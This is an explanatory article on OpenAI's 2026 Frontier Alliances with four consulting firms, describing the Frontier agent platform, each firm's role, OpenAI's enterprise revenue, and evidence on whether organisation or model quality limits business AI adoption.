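# OpenAI's 2026 partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini

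## Why OpenAI turned to consulting firms in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced the Frontier Alliances, multi-year partnerships with the consulting firms McKinsey & Company, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. The firms agreed to help large companies adopt Frontier, the platform OpenAI had introduced on 5 February for building, running and supervising AI agents. Reuters reported on the day of the announcement that the stated aim was to move corporate clients from pilot projects to full-scale deployment.

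OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) that the "limiting factor" for businesses seeking value from AI was how they built and ran agents, not the intelligence of the models. It had used almost the same sentence eighteen days earlier, when it introduced Frontier. Because OpenAI sells models, it has an interest in attributing disappointing results to something other than the models.

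### Agents, pilots and production

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out a task with several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, an agent takes the actions itself. In OpenAI's example of handling a customer's problem, the agent pulls the background from the company's customer database, checks the relevant policies, files the update, and hands the case to a person only when it needs to. OpenAI calls agents in companies "AI coworkers".

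OpenAI (2026) described a more technical case in its launch announcement for Frontier. Engineers at an unnamed customer spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents gathered the simulation logs, internal documents and code for each failure, then proposed the most likely cause and what to do next. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to find a cause from about four hours per failure to a few minutes.

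A pilot is a limited trial of such a system outside a company's normal operations, while production means regular use in the company's real work. An agent can do well in a pilot and still be far from production. In a pilot, a small team might run the customer-service agent on a few hundred old cases and check every result by hand. Before using it on live cases, the company has to connect it to the real customer records, decide which records it may change and when a person takes over, and make someone responsible for its mistakes. The staff around it also have to work differently. Consultants call this change management, and a better model does little to help with it.

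OpenAI attributed much of the difficulty to scattered data. Large companies keep their information in many separate systems, often with several cloud providers, so each new agent can access only part of it and "can end up adding complexity instead of helping". BCG (2026), announcing the alliance, similarly blamed fragmented tools, one-off connections between systems, and too little control and change management. Both companies sell remedies for these problems, so customers' accounts are better evidence. Many businesses that had tried to deploy AI at scale told Reuters of practical obstacles that models alone did not remove, though Reuters gave no figure.

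### Strategy consultants, systems integrators and forward deployed engineers

Strategy consultants advise a company's leaders on where to use a technology and how to reorganise the business around it. Systems integrators connect new software to a client's existing systems and data, and often run it afterwards. In *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, Kahn (2026) described McKinsey and BCG mainly as strategy advisers, and Accenture and Capgemini as integrators who deal with data architecture and cloud infrastructure. The roles overlap. BCG X, a BCG unit of nearly 3,000 technologists, designers and other specialists, builds software for clients, and Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy.

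A forward deployed engineer (FDE) is employed by a technology supplier but works inside the customer's organisation, building and installing systems. *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering* explains that an FDE might set up a chain of steps for an agent to follow, then adjust it to suit the client. The role is closely associated with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. By September 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising for FDEs, according to Fortune (2026).

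OpenAI already had a team of engineers working with customers before it signed the alliances. The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client* relayed a report that these engineers were adapting models such as GPT-4o to clients' own data and building custom applications, in direct competition with Palantir and Accenture. Because they work with customers, the engineers can also tell OpenAI's researchers where the models fall short.

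Few companies can pay $10 million for a first project, and a supplier can hire and train only so many engineers. TechInformed reported that Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told CNBC that OpenAI brought in consulting firms because they already had deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach, and because demand for AI in business was more than any single company could meet. She gave Reuters another reason: "We do not want to build a model where we are doing the work." She said she expected clients to become self-sufficient over time.

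The expectation that clients will run the system by themselves fits the strategy firms better than the integrators. OpenAI describes Accenture's role as extending from initial strategy through to "long-term operation", a service for clients who need continuing help.

Makers of large business software packages have long relied on consulting firms to recommend and install their products. Constellation Research's *New tech, same enterprise playbook* argued that AI companies were copying this model because agents need connections to a client's systems and knowledge of its processes, neither of which comes with the product.

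### OpenAI's business at the start of 2026

OpenAI wanted enterprise customers, meaning companies and other organisations, to bring in half of its revenue. Finance chief Sarah Friar told CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they brought in about 40% and could reach 50% by the end of the year, in an interview that Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026) dates to 21 January. EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase* noted that OpenAI had more than a million business customers at the time.

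Raising enterprise's share of revenue from 40 to 50 percent would have taken more growth than the ten-point change suggests. Enterprise revenue would have had to grow by half to match consumer revenue even if consumer revenue stayed flat, and OpenAI planned for consumer revenue to grow too.

OpenAI as a whole was growing fast. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), posted on the company's site on 18 January, gave annualised revenue of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it measures a rate rather than money already earned. Friar named "practical adoption" as the company's focus for 2026, meaning closing the gap between what AI could do and what people, companies and countries were doing with it. Later that month she spoke of a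 "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value that companies were getting from it (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). The wording of the February announcement therefore reflected what was already company policy in January.

In early March The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by the end of February, up 17% from $21.4 billion two months earlier. The report cited a person familiar with the figure, which Reuters could not verify, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue*. OpenAI calculates such figures by multiplying the last four weeks' revenue by twelve, Muppidi explained in *Sources*. The alliances were less than a week old at the end of February, so they can have contributed almost nothing. If businesses still accounted for 40% of revenue, they were paying OpenAI at a rate of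 about $10 billion a year. Friar confirmed the 40% starting share in August, telling shareholders that the company had "entered the year at 60-40", and enterprise revenue had moved ahead by then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

Dresser's appointment was part of the same effort. OpenAI named her its first chief revenue officer on 9 December 2025. The headline of the Associated Press' *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025) presented the move as an attempt to tackle losses of several billion dollars. Dresser had been chief executive of Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, and before that had spent more than a decade at Salesforce building sales organisations for some of its largest customers. OpenAI (2025) said she would oversee its global revenue strategy, including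 enterprise sales and support for existing customers. Salesforce itself depends on consulting firms to market and install its software, as Kahn pointed out, so Dresser had long worked for a company that sold the way OpenAI was about to. In August 2026 she announced that she was leaving, and OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

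OpenAI's main rival for business customers was Anthropic, which had gained ground with Claude Code, an agent that writes software. In January 2026 Anthropic added Claude Cowork, which *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described as a general-purpose agent that reads, analyses and creates files on a user's computer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said enterprise customers made up 80% of its business. *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (Axios, 2026) put its annualised revenue in February at $14 billion, which implies about $11 billion from businesses, perhaps already more than OpenAI's, if the two companies count revenue the same way. *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026* reported an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise use of AI models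 at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 27%, down from 50% in 2023.

### OpenAI's earlier deals with consulting firms

By February 2026, OpenAI had worked with consultants for three years. Its first public alliance with a consulting firm was with Bain & Company, a strategy firm that competes with McKinsey and BCG. Bain announced the alliance on 21 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT launched, with Coca-Cola as the first client (Bain & Company, 2023). Bain had already built OpenAI's technology into its own research and knowledge systems, and now offered to do the same for others. Projects under development included software that wrote scripts for call-centre sales and service staff as they spoke to customers, advertising copy and images made with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, and tools to help financial advisers analyse their conversations with clients.

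OpenAI and Bain expanded their alliance on 17 October 2024. Bain set up an OpenAI Center of Excellence with its own technical staff, and the two companies agreed to design products together, first for retail and for healthcare and life sciences. According to Bain & Company (2024), they had worked together since 2022, before they announced the alliance.

On 29 May 2024, the American and British firms of PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, became the first reseller and largest user of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations (PwC, 2024). PwC planned to give the product to about 75,000 employees in the United States and 26,000 in Britain, according to The Decoder's *PwC inks deal with OpenAI to become first ChatGPT Enterprise reseller*. It would sell licences to clients and point to its own staff's use of the product as proof that it worked.

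Accenture followed on 1 December 2025, twelve weeks before it joined the Frontier Alliances (Accenture, 2025). It agreed to equip tens of thousands of its people with ChatGPT Enterprise and to put more of them through OpenAI's certification courses than any other company. The two companies also started a joint programme for clients, which gave Accenture OpenAI's implementation and security guides. OpenAI wrote that Accenture would use AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents, to design and test custom agents for clients in areas such as customer service, supply chain and finance.

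Much of what OpenAI offered in February 2026 had a precedent. Bain had a dedicated team from 2024, Accenture had certified staff and agents from 2025, and BCG described its part in the alliances as an expansion of an existing partnership. Dresser told Reuters that the new programme differed from the earlier work because it would help companies build AI into their core workflows instead of running isolated experiments. Yet Bain had already promised in 2023 to embed AI in its clients' operations. The technology had changed since then. Most of Bain's first projects gave a person a script, a draft or an analysis to work from, while an agent on Frontier is supposed to finish the task.

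The form of the deal was also new. OpenAI had signed its earlier partners one at a time, on terms that differed from firm to firm. In February it brought four firms into a single programme around one product, with dedicated practice groups at each firm and OpenAI's own engineers working beside them on client projects. Bain and PwC were not among the four. Quinn observed in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four firms had already made agreements with OpenAI's competitors.

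## What the partnerships offer and how the Frontier platform works

Frontier is the product at the centre of the alliances. A company uses it to connect its agents to its data, set their permissions and check their work. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* that the agents can also operate other business software, such as Salesforce and Workday. Dresser said in Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) that most companies still lacked "a simple way to unleash the power of agents as teammates".

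OpenAI already offered tools for building agents, including AgentKit and the Agents SDK, a kit of ready-made code for programmers. It told VentureBeat that Frontier would not replace them. According to OpenAI, Frontier differs by bringing an agent's data, the place where it runs and the evaluation of its work into a single platform.

### The parts of Frontier

OpenAI modelled Frontier on the way companies take on staff, a comparison TechInformed highlighted in its report on the launch. A new employee has to learn how the business works, get a computer, receive feedback and carry a pass that opens only some doors, and Frontier has a counterpart to each of these.

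The lowest layer, Business Context, connects data warehouses (large stores of company records), customer databases, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that every agent works from the same information. OpenAI called the result a "semantic layer for the enterprise". In data engineering, a semantic layer is a set of shared definitions that people and programs use to interpret raw records. For instance, a sales department may count anyone who has signed a contract as a customer, while the finance department counts only those who have paid. An agent that draws on both databases without a common definition will produce totals that do not match. In its public descriptions, OpenAI does not specify how much of this layer Frontier can build automatically and how much the customer's staff or consultants have to write by hand.

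Agent Execution is the environment above it, where agents read files, run code and use other software. A company can run its agents on its own machines, in its cloud account or on OpenAI's servers, and several agents can work on one task at the same time. Frontier prioritizes fast responses from OpenAI's models for urgent work.

This layer also handles memory. An AI model keeps nothing between conversations unless the software around it stores the information and supplies it again. Frontier stores an agent's past interactions as what OpenAI calls memories, which the agent can use later. For example, an agent that has handled hundreds of late parcels might retain the fact that one carrier's tracking data runs a day behind. Parameter, a news site, reported that agents on Frontier share skills as well as memory. In agent software, a skill is usually a packaged set of instructions for one kind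 of task, such as processing a return, that several agents can reuse. Sharing saves a company from teaching each agent separately, but one mistaken memory or badly written skill can affect every agent that relies on it.

Frontier also has built-in tools for evaluating agents. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, inferred from OpenAI's promotional images that users can choose between two kinds of measure. One compares an agent's output with known correct answers to measure accuracy. The other uses a language model to grade qualities that have no single right answer, such as politeness. OpenAI says that agents and their human managers can both see what is working, and that the agents improve as a result. Its launch post did not explain what changes when an agent improves, which a company in a regulated industry would want to know. It could be the agent's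 instructions, its memories or the model itself.

Each agent has its own identity, which works much like an employee's account. Without one, an agent would have to use an employee's login, which would give it all of that person's permissions and record its actions under that person's name. With its own account, an agent that answers questions about deliveries can have access to shipping records but not payroll. OpenAI's current product page describes a single identity and access system for employees and agents, in which a company can limit an agent to exactly what its task requires. Companies can also decide which employees or groups may use each agent.

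Frontier includes monitoring and detailed logs so that a manager or auditor can trace what an agent did. The logs can help a company find out why an agent cancelled an order, for example. OpenAI says Frontier is in line with security standards including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. These standards cover how a supplier protects data and manages its systems, not whether an agent makes good decisions.

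Frontier can manage agents that a company has written itself, as well as agents from OpenAI and other suppliers. Employees can reach these agents through ChatGPT, through OpenAI's web browser Atlas or inside the business applications they already use. OpenAI recruited a small group of software makers, which it calls Frontier Partners, to build agents for the platform. They include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Decagon and Sierra, which make customer-service agents. The Frontier Alliances are separate partnerships with the consulting firms, which help clients put agents to use.

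OpenAI presents this openness as a safeguard for customers, who can keep the data formats, applications and agents they already have. It offers less protection for what a company might want to take with it if it leaves Frontier. After two years of use, much of the value would lie in the memories, evaluations and shared definitions built up on the platform, and OpenAI's launch post contains nothing about moving those to a competitor's product.

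Most of this account comes from OpenAI's own descriptions. *Management for Agents* said that OpenAI had revealed little about Frontier at launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* reported that details were still scarce when OpenAI announced the partnerships.

### How an agent would settle a complaint

OpenAI devoted one sentence of the alliance announcement to its example of the agent that resolves a customer's problem, and named no company that used it. To make the steps easier to follow, suppose a customer writes to an online shop that it has charged her twice for a $60 pair of shoes.

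The agent first reads the customer's record. Frontier connects it to the customer database and provides the account it uses to log in. The shop has to approve that account and decide what it can see, probably past orders but not full card numbers. The shop also has to sort out its records, because the order may be in the customer database, the two payments in a separate billing system, and a refund already started by a colleague in a third. If the customer appears twice under different email addresses, the agent may find only one of the charges and tell her that she is mistaken. Someone at the shop must decide which system to rely on when the records conflict, and someone must check that the arrangement complies with privacy law. The agent also needs a way to confirm that the person writing is the customer.

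The agent then checks the shop's refund policy. Current models are good at applying a written rule to a case, and the context layer can give them the right document if the shop has one and keeps it up to date. In many companies, part of the real policy is unwritten. Experienced staff may refund a loyal customer after the deadline, or know that a certain payment provider often shows a charge twice for a day before one charge disappears. In the second case, an agent that follows the written rule would refund a payment the shop never received. Before the agent can do the job properly, somebody has to find these habits, decide which to keep and write them down. OpenAI makes a similar point in its help article on Presence, a later product for customer-service agents: "A Presence agent does not become production-ready simply by ingesting documents" (OpenAI).

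Filing the update is riskier because the agent now changes something. Frontier supplies the environment in which the agent enters the refund, the permissions that allow or block it, and the log that records it. The shop sets the limits, and might let the agent refund up to $100 alone but require a person's approval above that. A higher limit means fewer interruptions for staff but a larger loss when the agent is wrong. If an old billing system has no interface that lets other software enter refunds, engineers have to build one. The shop also needs a way to reverse a mistaken entry before it reaches the accounts.

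OpenAI's agent hands a case to a person "only when needed", and the company has to decide when that is. The shop might choose any refund above the limit, any threat of legal action, and any case in which the records conflict. It also needs staff ready to take over, with a summary of what the agent has done, so that the customer does not have to start again. If the agent settles the simple complaints, the staff receive only the difficult ones, which take longer, and they can no longer meet a target for cases closed per hour that was fair last year. OpenAI and the consultants have this sort of reorganisation in mind when they speak of redesigning work.

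After the case is closed, Frontier's evaluation tools can help the shop judge how well the agent did, but the shop must choose the measure. The share of complaints settled without human help is easy to count but misleading if used alone, because an agent that wrongly refuses a refund and closes the case scores as well as one that pays it. A better test would include checking a sample of cases by hand and counting customers who come back with the same complaint.

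OpenAI uses Presence to run an agent of this type on its own English-language telephone support line. In its July announcement of the product, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agent verified callers, used their account details and resolved 75% of incoming issues without human help. Within weeks, it had matched or exceeded the benchmarks for OpenAI's human support staff. Changes to the agent during one ten-day period reduced the share of calls it passed to people by 15 percentage points. OpenAI was an unusually favourable customer, since it understood both the technology and the support line, and its launch team worked on the agent. A shop with three poorly matched databases and no such team could expect slower progress.

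### What each consulting firm does

Much of the remaining work in the complaint example involves changing how a client's departments operate or connecting old computer systems. OpenAI assigned the departmental changes mainly to McKinsey and BCG, while Accenture and Capgemini do both kinds of work.

| Firm | Main work with Frontier | Resources it brings | Likely part in the complaint example |
|---|---|---|---|
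| McKinsey | Helps leaders choose where to use agents and redesign the operating model | QuantumBlack, its AI arm | Deciding whether complaints are a good place to start, and what service staff will do afterwards |
| BCG | Links AI to business strategy, governance and change management | BCG X, its technology-building unit | Setting rules for approvals and handovers, and preparing staff to work with the agent |
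| Accenture | Covers strategy, data systems, deployment and long-term operation | Integration teams, and experience where security requirements are strict | Connecting customer and billing records, then running the agent |
| Capgemini | Builds Frontier into a client's systems and sets up the processes for running agents | Expertise in cloud computing, applications and data in particular industries | Connecting the systems and keeping the agent's work consistent |

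The last column is an inference from the firms' general roles, since OpenAI did not divide up its own example. Consultants use "operating model" to mean who does which work in a company and who has the authority to decide. For the shoe shop, changing it could mean moving refund decisions from finance to customer service, so that an agent and the people supervising it can settle a case without waiting for another team.

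McKinsey, like BCG, helps with implementation as well as advice. Its QuantumBlack unit helps clients integrate agents into their most valuable processes. BCG's partner page (BCG, 2026) listed health care, financial services, insurance, cars, retail and the public sector among the fields in which joint BCG and OpenAI teams would work. Several of these are heavily regulated, so deciding what an agent may do alone takes more work.

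Accenture has the broadest role, which includes modernising the client's data architecture, the way its databases are organised and connected. This can be the most expensive part of a project, and companies often need it whether or not they use agents. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, gave a commercial reason for joining, saying the partnership positioned the firm "at the cutting edge of what's possible".

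A client could therefore hire Accenture or Capgemini for an entire project, or take advice from McKinsey or BCG and have someone else connect the systems. OpenAI announced no rule for which firm leads when two want the same client. OpenAI needs all four firms to consider Frontier worth recommending, but they compete with each other for much of the work it creates.

### What the two sides promised, and what they kept private

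Each of the four firms promised to invest in a dedicated practice group (a standing team that specialises in one subject) and to have staff certified on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI promised that its forward deployed engineers would work alongside the firms on client projects. Reuters' *OpenAI deepens partnerships with consulting giants to push enterprise AI beyond pilot* (2026) presented this arrangement as the core of the initiative. OpenAI also offered technical resources, access to its product and research teams, and "roadmap insight", meaning some advance knowledge of its planned releases.

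Advance knowledge is useful to an integrator because OpenAI changes its products so often. In February, by its own count, it was releasing something new roughly every three days. A firm that knows what is coming can avoid spending months connecting a client's systems to a feature that OpenAI is about to replace. OpenAI benefits too. Kahn noted that the consultants supply industry knowledge that OpenAI lacks in-house, and its engineers can pick up some of it by working alongside them.

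Neither OpenAI nor the firms said how many consultants would join the practice groups, how much the firms would invest or how many engineers OpenAI would send. The announcement mentions tens of thousands of Accenture employees, but they are users of ChatGPT Enterprise under the December 2025 agreement. Using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails does not equip an employee to connect Frontier to a client's billing system.

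Parameter reported that OpenAI declined to share financial details. OpenAI's announcement and BCG's press release include no revenue-sharing terms and no targets for sales or the number of clients. They also omit how many years "multi-year" means and who bears the cost if an agent that OpenAI and a consulting firm installed together makes an expensive mistake.

The missing terms matter most to clients. Kahn reported that the firms would help sell Frontier as well as install it. A consulting firm that earned a commission on each sale would have a reason to recommend Frontier even to a client that might do better with another product or no agents. OpenAI and BCG have published nothing that confirms or rules out such commissions. Even without them, a firm that has paid to train a team on one supplier's technology has an incentive to find work for that team.

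Neither side announced any exclusivity. The four firms could still work with OpenAI's rivals, and Quinn named Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company, among those they already had agreements with. BCG's release directed readers to its other technology partnerships. OpenAI could also work with other consultants, and by June it was preparing to open a three-tier partner programme to firms of all sizes, including Bain and PwC, according to *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026).

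On 27 February, four days after the alliances, OpenAI named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, as the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier. This was part of a wider agreement under which Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and the rest subject to conditions (OpenAI (2026)). This exclusivity does not limit who may advise customers on Frontier or install it for them.

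### Availability and changes during 2026

In February, the consulting firms were forming teams around Frontier, though most of their clients could not yet buy it. OpenAI offered the platform to "a limited set of customers", told others to contact its sales staff, and said it would become more widely available over the next few months. It named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the platform's first adopters. Dozens more companies, including the bank BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had "already piloted Frontier's approach", a phrase that could cover earlier projects with OpenAI's engineers as well as use of the platform itself.

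The agreement with Amazon gave customers a second way to buy Frontier. According to VentureBeat, Frontier would run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, if bought directly from OpenAI, and entirely on Amazon's servers if bought through AWS. For a company that already keeps most of its data with Amazon, buying through AWS could reduce an integrator's work linking two clouds and spare the company's security staff from approving a new supplier.

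OpenAI and Amazon also agreed to develop a Stateful Runtime Environment, in which agents keep track of earlier work and can use a company's tools and data over a long project. In April OpenAI announced a related product, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. It combines OpenAI's models, the software that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Amazon's system for operating agents. Customers can build agents that preserve context through long assignments and use the identities and permissions already set up in AWS. AWS still labels it a preview on the product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. The product overlaps with Frontier in memory, permissions and execution, so some companies might reasonably choose it instead.

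OpenAI's plans for Frontier became more ambitious in the meantime. On 8 April, Dresser wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026) that Frontier would be the layer "governing all of a company's agents". Employees would work through a separate "superapp" that combined ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser that agents could operate. She named the four consulting firms as partners in this effort, together with AWS and the data companies Databricks and Snowflake. In September, OpenAI followed the superapp part of her plan by introducing agents that could take on continuing responsibilities and opening ChatGPT as a place where people and agents could work together (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

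Some of the first customers expanded their use. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* that by the end of June HP was extending Frontier to customer service, software development and internal operations. The current product page does not mention limited access, which suggests that OpenAI has opened the platform to more companies. The page lists no price. OpenAI still pairs customers with engineers, who now come from the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), the services business it launched in May. The page describes the same layers of context, execution and evaluation as the launch post, so Frontier's basic design has changed little.

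The larger change was Presence, which arrived on 22 July and is a more specialised product for the kind of work in OpenAI's complaint example. A company starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims, and gives the agent only the information and access the job requires. The company also sets the policies, the required approvals and when a person takes over. The agent can work by voice or chat.

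The way an agent improves is also clearer with Presence than it was at the Frontier launch. Codex examines past conversations and the cases the agent handed to people, then proposes changes. The company's staff can test each change against the version in use and approve it before a controlled release. Before launch, they can run the agent through simulated requests, including rare and risky ones, and check whether it reached the right result, followed policy and handed over to a person at the right moment.

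OpenAI's help article sets out six stages for a Presence project:

1. Define the business results, the measures of success and the first tasks.
2. Connect the necessary systems and write in the policies, permissions and handover rules.
3. Complete security, privacy and legal reviews.
4. Run simulations and acceptance tests.
5. Release the agent gradually and monitor the results.
6. Review the evidence and make tested improvements.

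Only the fourth and sixth stages depend mainly on product features. The others require decisions from the customer's managers, lawyers and engineers. Five months after the alliances, OpenAI still did not offer a version that customers could set up alone. Its engineers and "select global systems integrators" lead the projects. OpenAI did not name the integrators, but the description fits Accenture and Capgemini better than the strategy firms.

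OpenAI also limits access to Presence, choosing customers by how well the task suits the product, how ready the company is and whether enough trained people are available to install it. It prices each project separately. OpenAI described Presence as "battle-tested" at its launch, but the outside customers it named were at an early stage. BBVA was exploring voice support for everyday banking in Mexico, the Japanese technology group SoftBank was testing conversations with customers, and IAG was exploring support during events such as severe weather.

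For simpler tasks, OpenAI offers Workspace Agents, which employees create and share inside ChatGPT or Slack without a managed installation. By late 2026, a company that wanted agents from OpenAI could choose among Frontier, Presence, Workspace Agents and the Amazon product, which differed in their suppliers, controls and amount of outside help. The consulting firms had signed up to deploy Frontier, but advising a client now also meant working out which of the four products it needed.

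## Is deployment the real obstacle, and do consultants remove it?

OpenAI and the four consulting firms argue that AI models can already do far more than companies use them for. In April 2026 Dresser called this gap a "capability overhang". On this view, a company that buys a better model will notice little difference if its records stay scattered and its staff work as before. It benefits when it redesigns the work, connects its data, sets controls and persuades staff to use the agents. Consulting firms organised such changes for earlier business software, so they seem well placed to do it again.

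The firms' chief executives made the same case in OpenAI's February announcement. Christoph Schweizer of BCG said that "AI alone does not drive transformation", and Julie Sweet of Accenture said that changing a business takes more than great models. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) had already argued that technologies from the steam engine to the semiconductor created significant economic value only after firms found ways to use them at scale.

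*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites work from the 1990s by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein, who found something similar in business computing. Companies had to invent a lot themselves before a general-purpose technology became useful to them. Tools on the market could save them little of this work because it depended on knowledge of their own processes. Castellacci gives a recent example from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which bought an assistant that SAP sells with its business software and supplied it with records of the firm's past system migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. Competitors that buy the same assistant would not have KPMG's records.

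The argument for the alliances depends on two claims. The first is that organisation, not model quality, limits what companies get from AI. The second is that outside consultants ease this limit better than a company's own staff or a better model would. A company could accept the first claim and still decide to reorganise without consultants. The research on business computing gives it a reason to, since the knowledge that mattered was already inside the company.

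### Does organisation hold companies back more than the models do?

McKinsey runs one of the most detailed surveys of AI in business, and it also sells advice on the problems the survey describes. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people, collected between 4 May and 8 June. Of these, 89% said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 44% said they were scaling it across the organisation, up from 38% a year earlier. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents, up from 27%, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

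Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. About 6%, also unchanged, attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them more productive. Time saved by an employee raises profit only if the company uses it to produce more or spend less, and someone other than the employee has to make that decision.

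Nearly three-quarters of the successful 6%, whom McKinsey calls "high performers", had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, concluded that the limiting factor was increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change", which is close to what OpenAI wrote in February. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group contains only 92 respondents, who estimated for themselves how much profit came from AI. They were also more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budgets on AI, so redesign was not the only difference. Success may also have led to redesign, since a company whose first agents succeeded would find it easier to win support for redesigning more of its work.

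The survey also points to cost as an obstacle, which OpenAI's contrast between models and organisation leaves out. One in five respondents said the cost of running AI had constrained its use. High performers reported this constraint on coding agents about three times as often as others did.

Other measures of adoption are much lower than McKinsey's. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compared McKinsey's result with data from the US Census Bureau and from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and spending software. He warned against treating the numbers as estimates of the same rate, because they cover different businesses and count different things. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University, applied a stricter test by looking for AI in the production and business processes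 of the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index.

| Source and date | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | American businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% |
| US Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | A representative sample of American businesses | Use in a business function in the previous two weeks | 19.8% |
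| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | AI in production or deeply integrated into the business | 21% |

Yu and colleagues extracted the paragraphs about AI from the annual reports that listed companies must file with the US securities regulator. They had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which meant use in production with stated financial expectations. The combined share was 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the deepest adopters. Companies are likely to boast less in these filings than in surveys, because the law forbids materially false statements in them. However, this method can miss companies that run useful agents without mentioning them to shareholders.

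The researchers found a "J-curve" in profit margins, which dip in the earlier stages of adoption and are higher among companies that have integrated AI deeply. Economists expect this pattern when a company pays for a technology before its management practices have caught up, so the finding fits OpenAI's account. Adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. The researchers make no claim about cause, and profitable companies may find it easier to pay for AI.

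Reorganisation is only one of three reasons that Yu and colleagues give for slow adoption. Another is accuracy, since a company cannot hand over a whole process until a model performs every part of it well enough. This matters less as models improve, but it contradicts the claim that intelligence is not the limit. The third is risk. A company that adopts a new technology gradually can learn where it goes wrong before much depends on it. Some of what Dresser calls an overhang may therefore be sensible caution, and a consultant who removed it would not be helping the client.

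Spending data also suggest that companies leave little work to agents alone. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of businesses' AI use. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found a much lower share in Ramp's data. Sunday's share of tokens, the units of text that models process, fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card transactions (6.5%). Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

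The weekly pattern is an imperfect test of autonomy. An agent that settles complaints by itself would do less on Sundays if fewer customers wrote in. Sunday's share can also fall while Sunday use rises, if weekday use rises faster. Still, a large shift to unattended agents should have raised Sunday's share at least slightly, but it fell. The data do not show whether companies supervise their agents because they have not reorganised or because they do not trust the results.

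OpenAI's own research suggests that model quality still matters to customers. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026) reported that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. It also found that larger gains on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work tasks, were associated with faster growth in use. Companies would have less reason to respond this way if better models had little to do with the value they get. The link is a correlation, though, and people in technical jobs, who use these models more often, may also find new tools easier to adopt.

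A theoretical paper, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), offers a way to reconcile the two explanations. In its model, an AI system of quality α (a number between 0 and 1) completes a step of difficulty d with probability α^d. Suppose a job has a hard step of difficulty 11 and an easy step of difficulty 1. At α = 0.90, the system succeeds at the easy step 90% of the time but at the hard step only about 31% of the time, so the company has good reason to keep a person on the hard step. At α = 0.99, it succeeds at the hard step about 90% of the time. At some quality between these two, handing both steps to the system as a chain becomes worthwhile, and each further improvement saves more than improvements did before that point.

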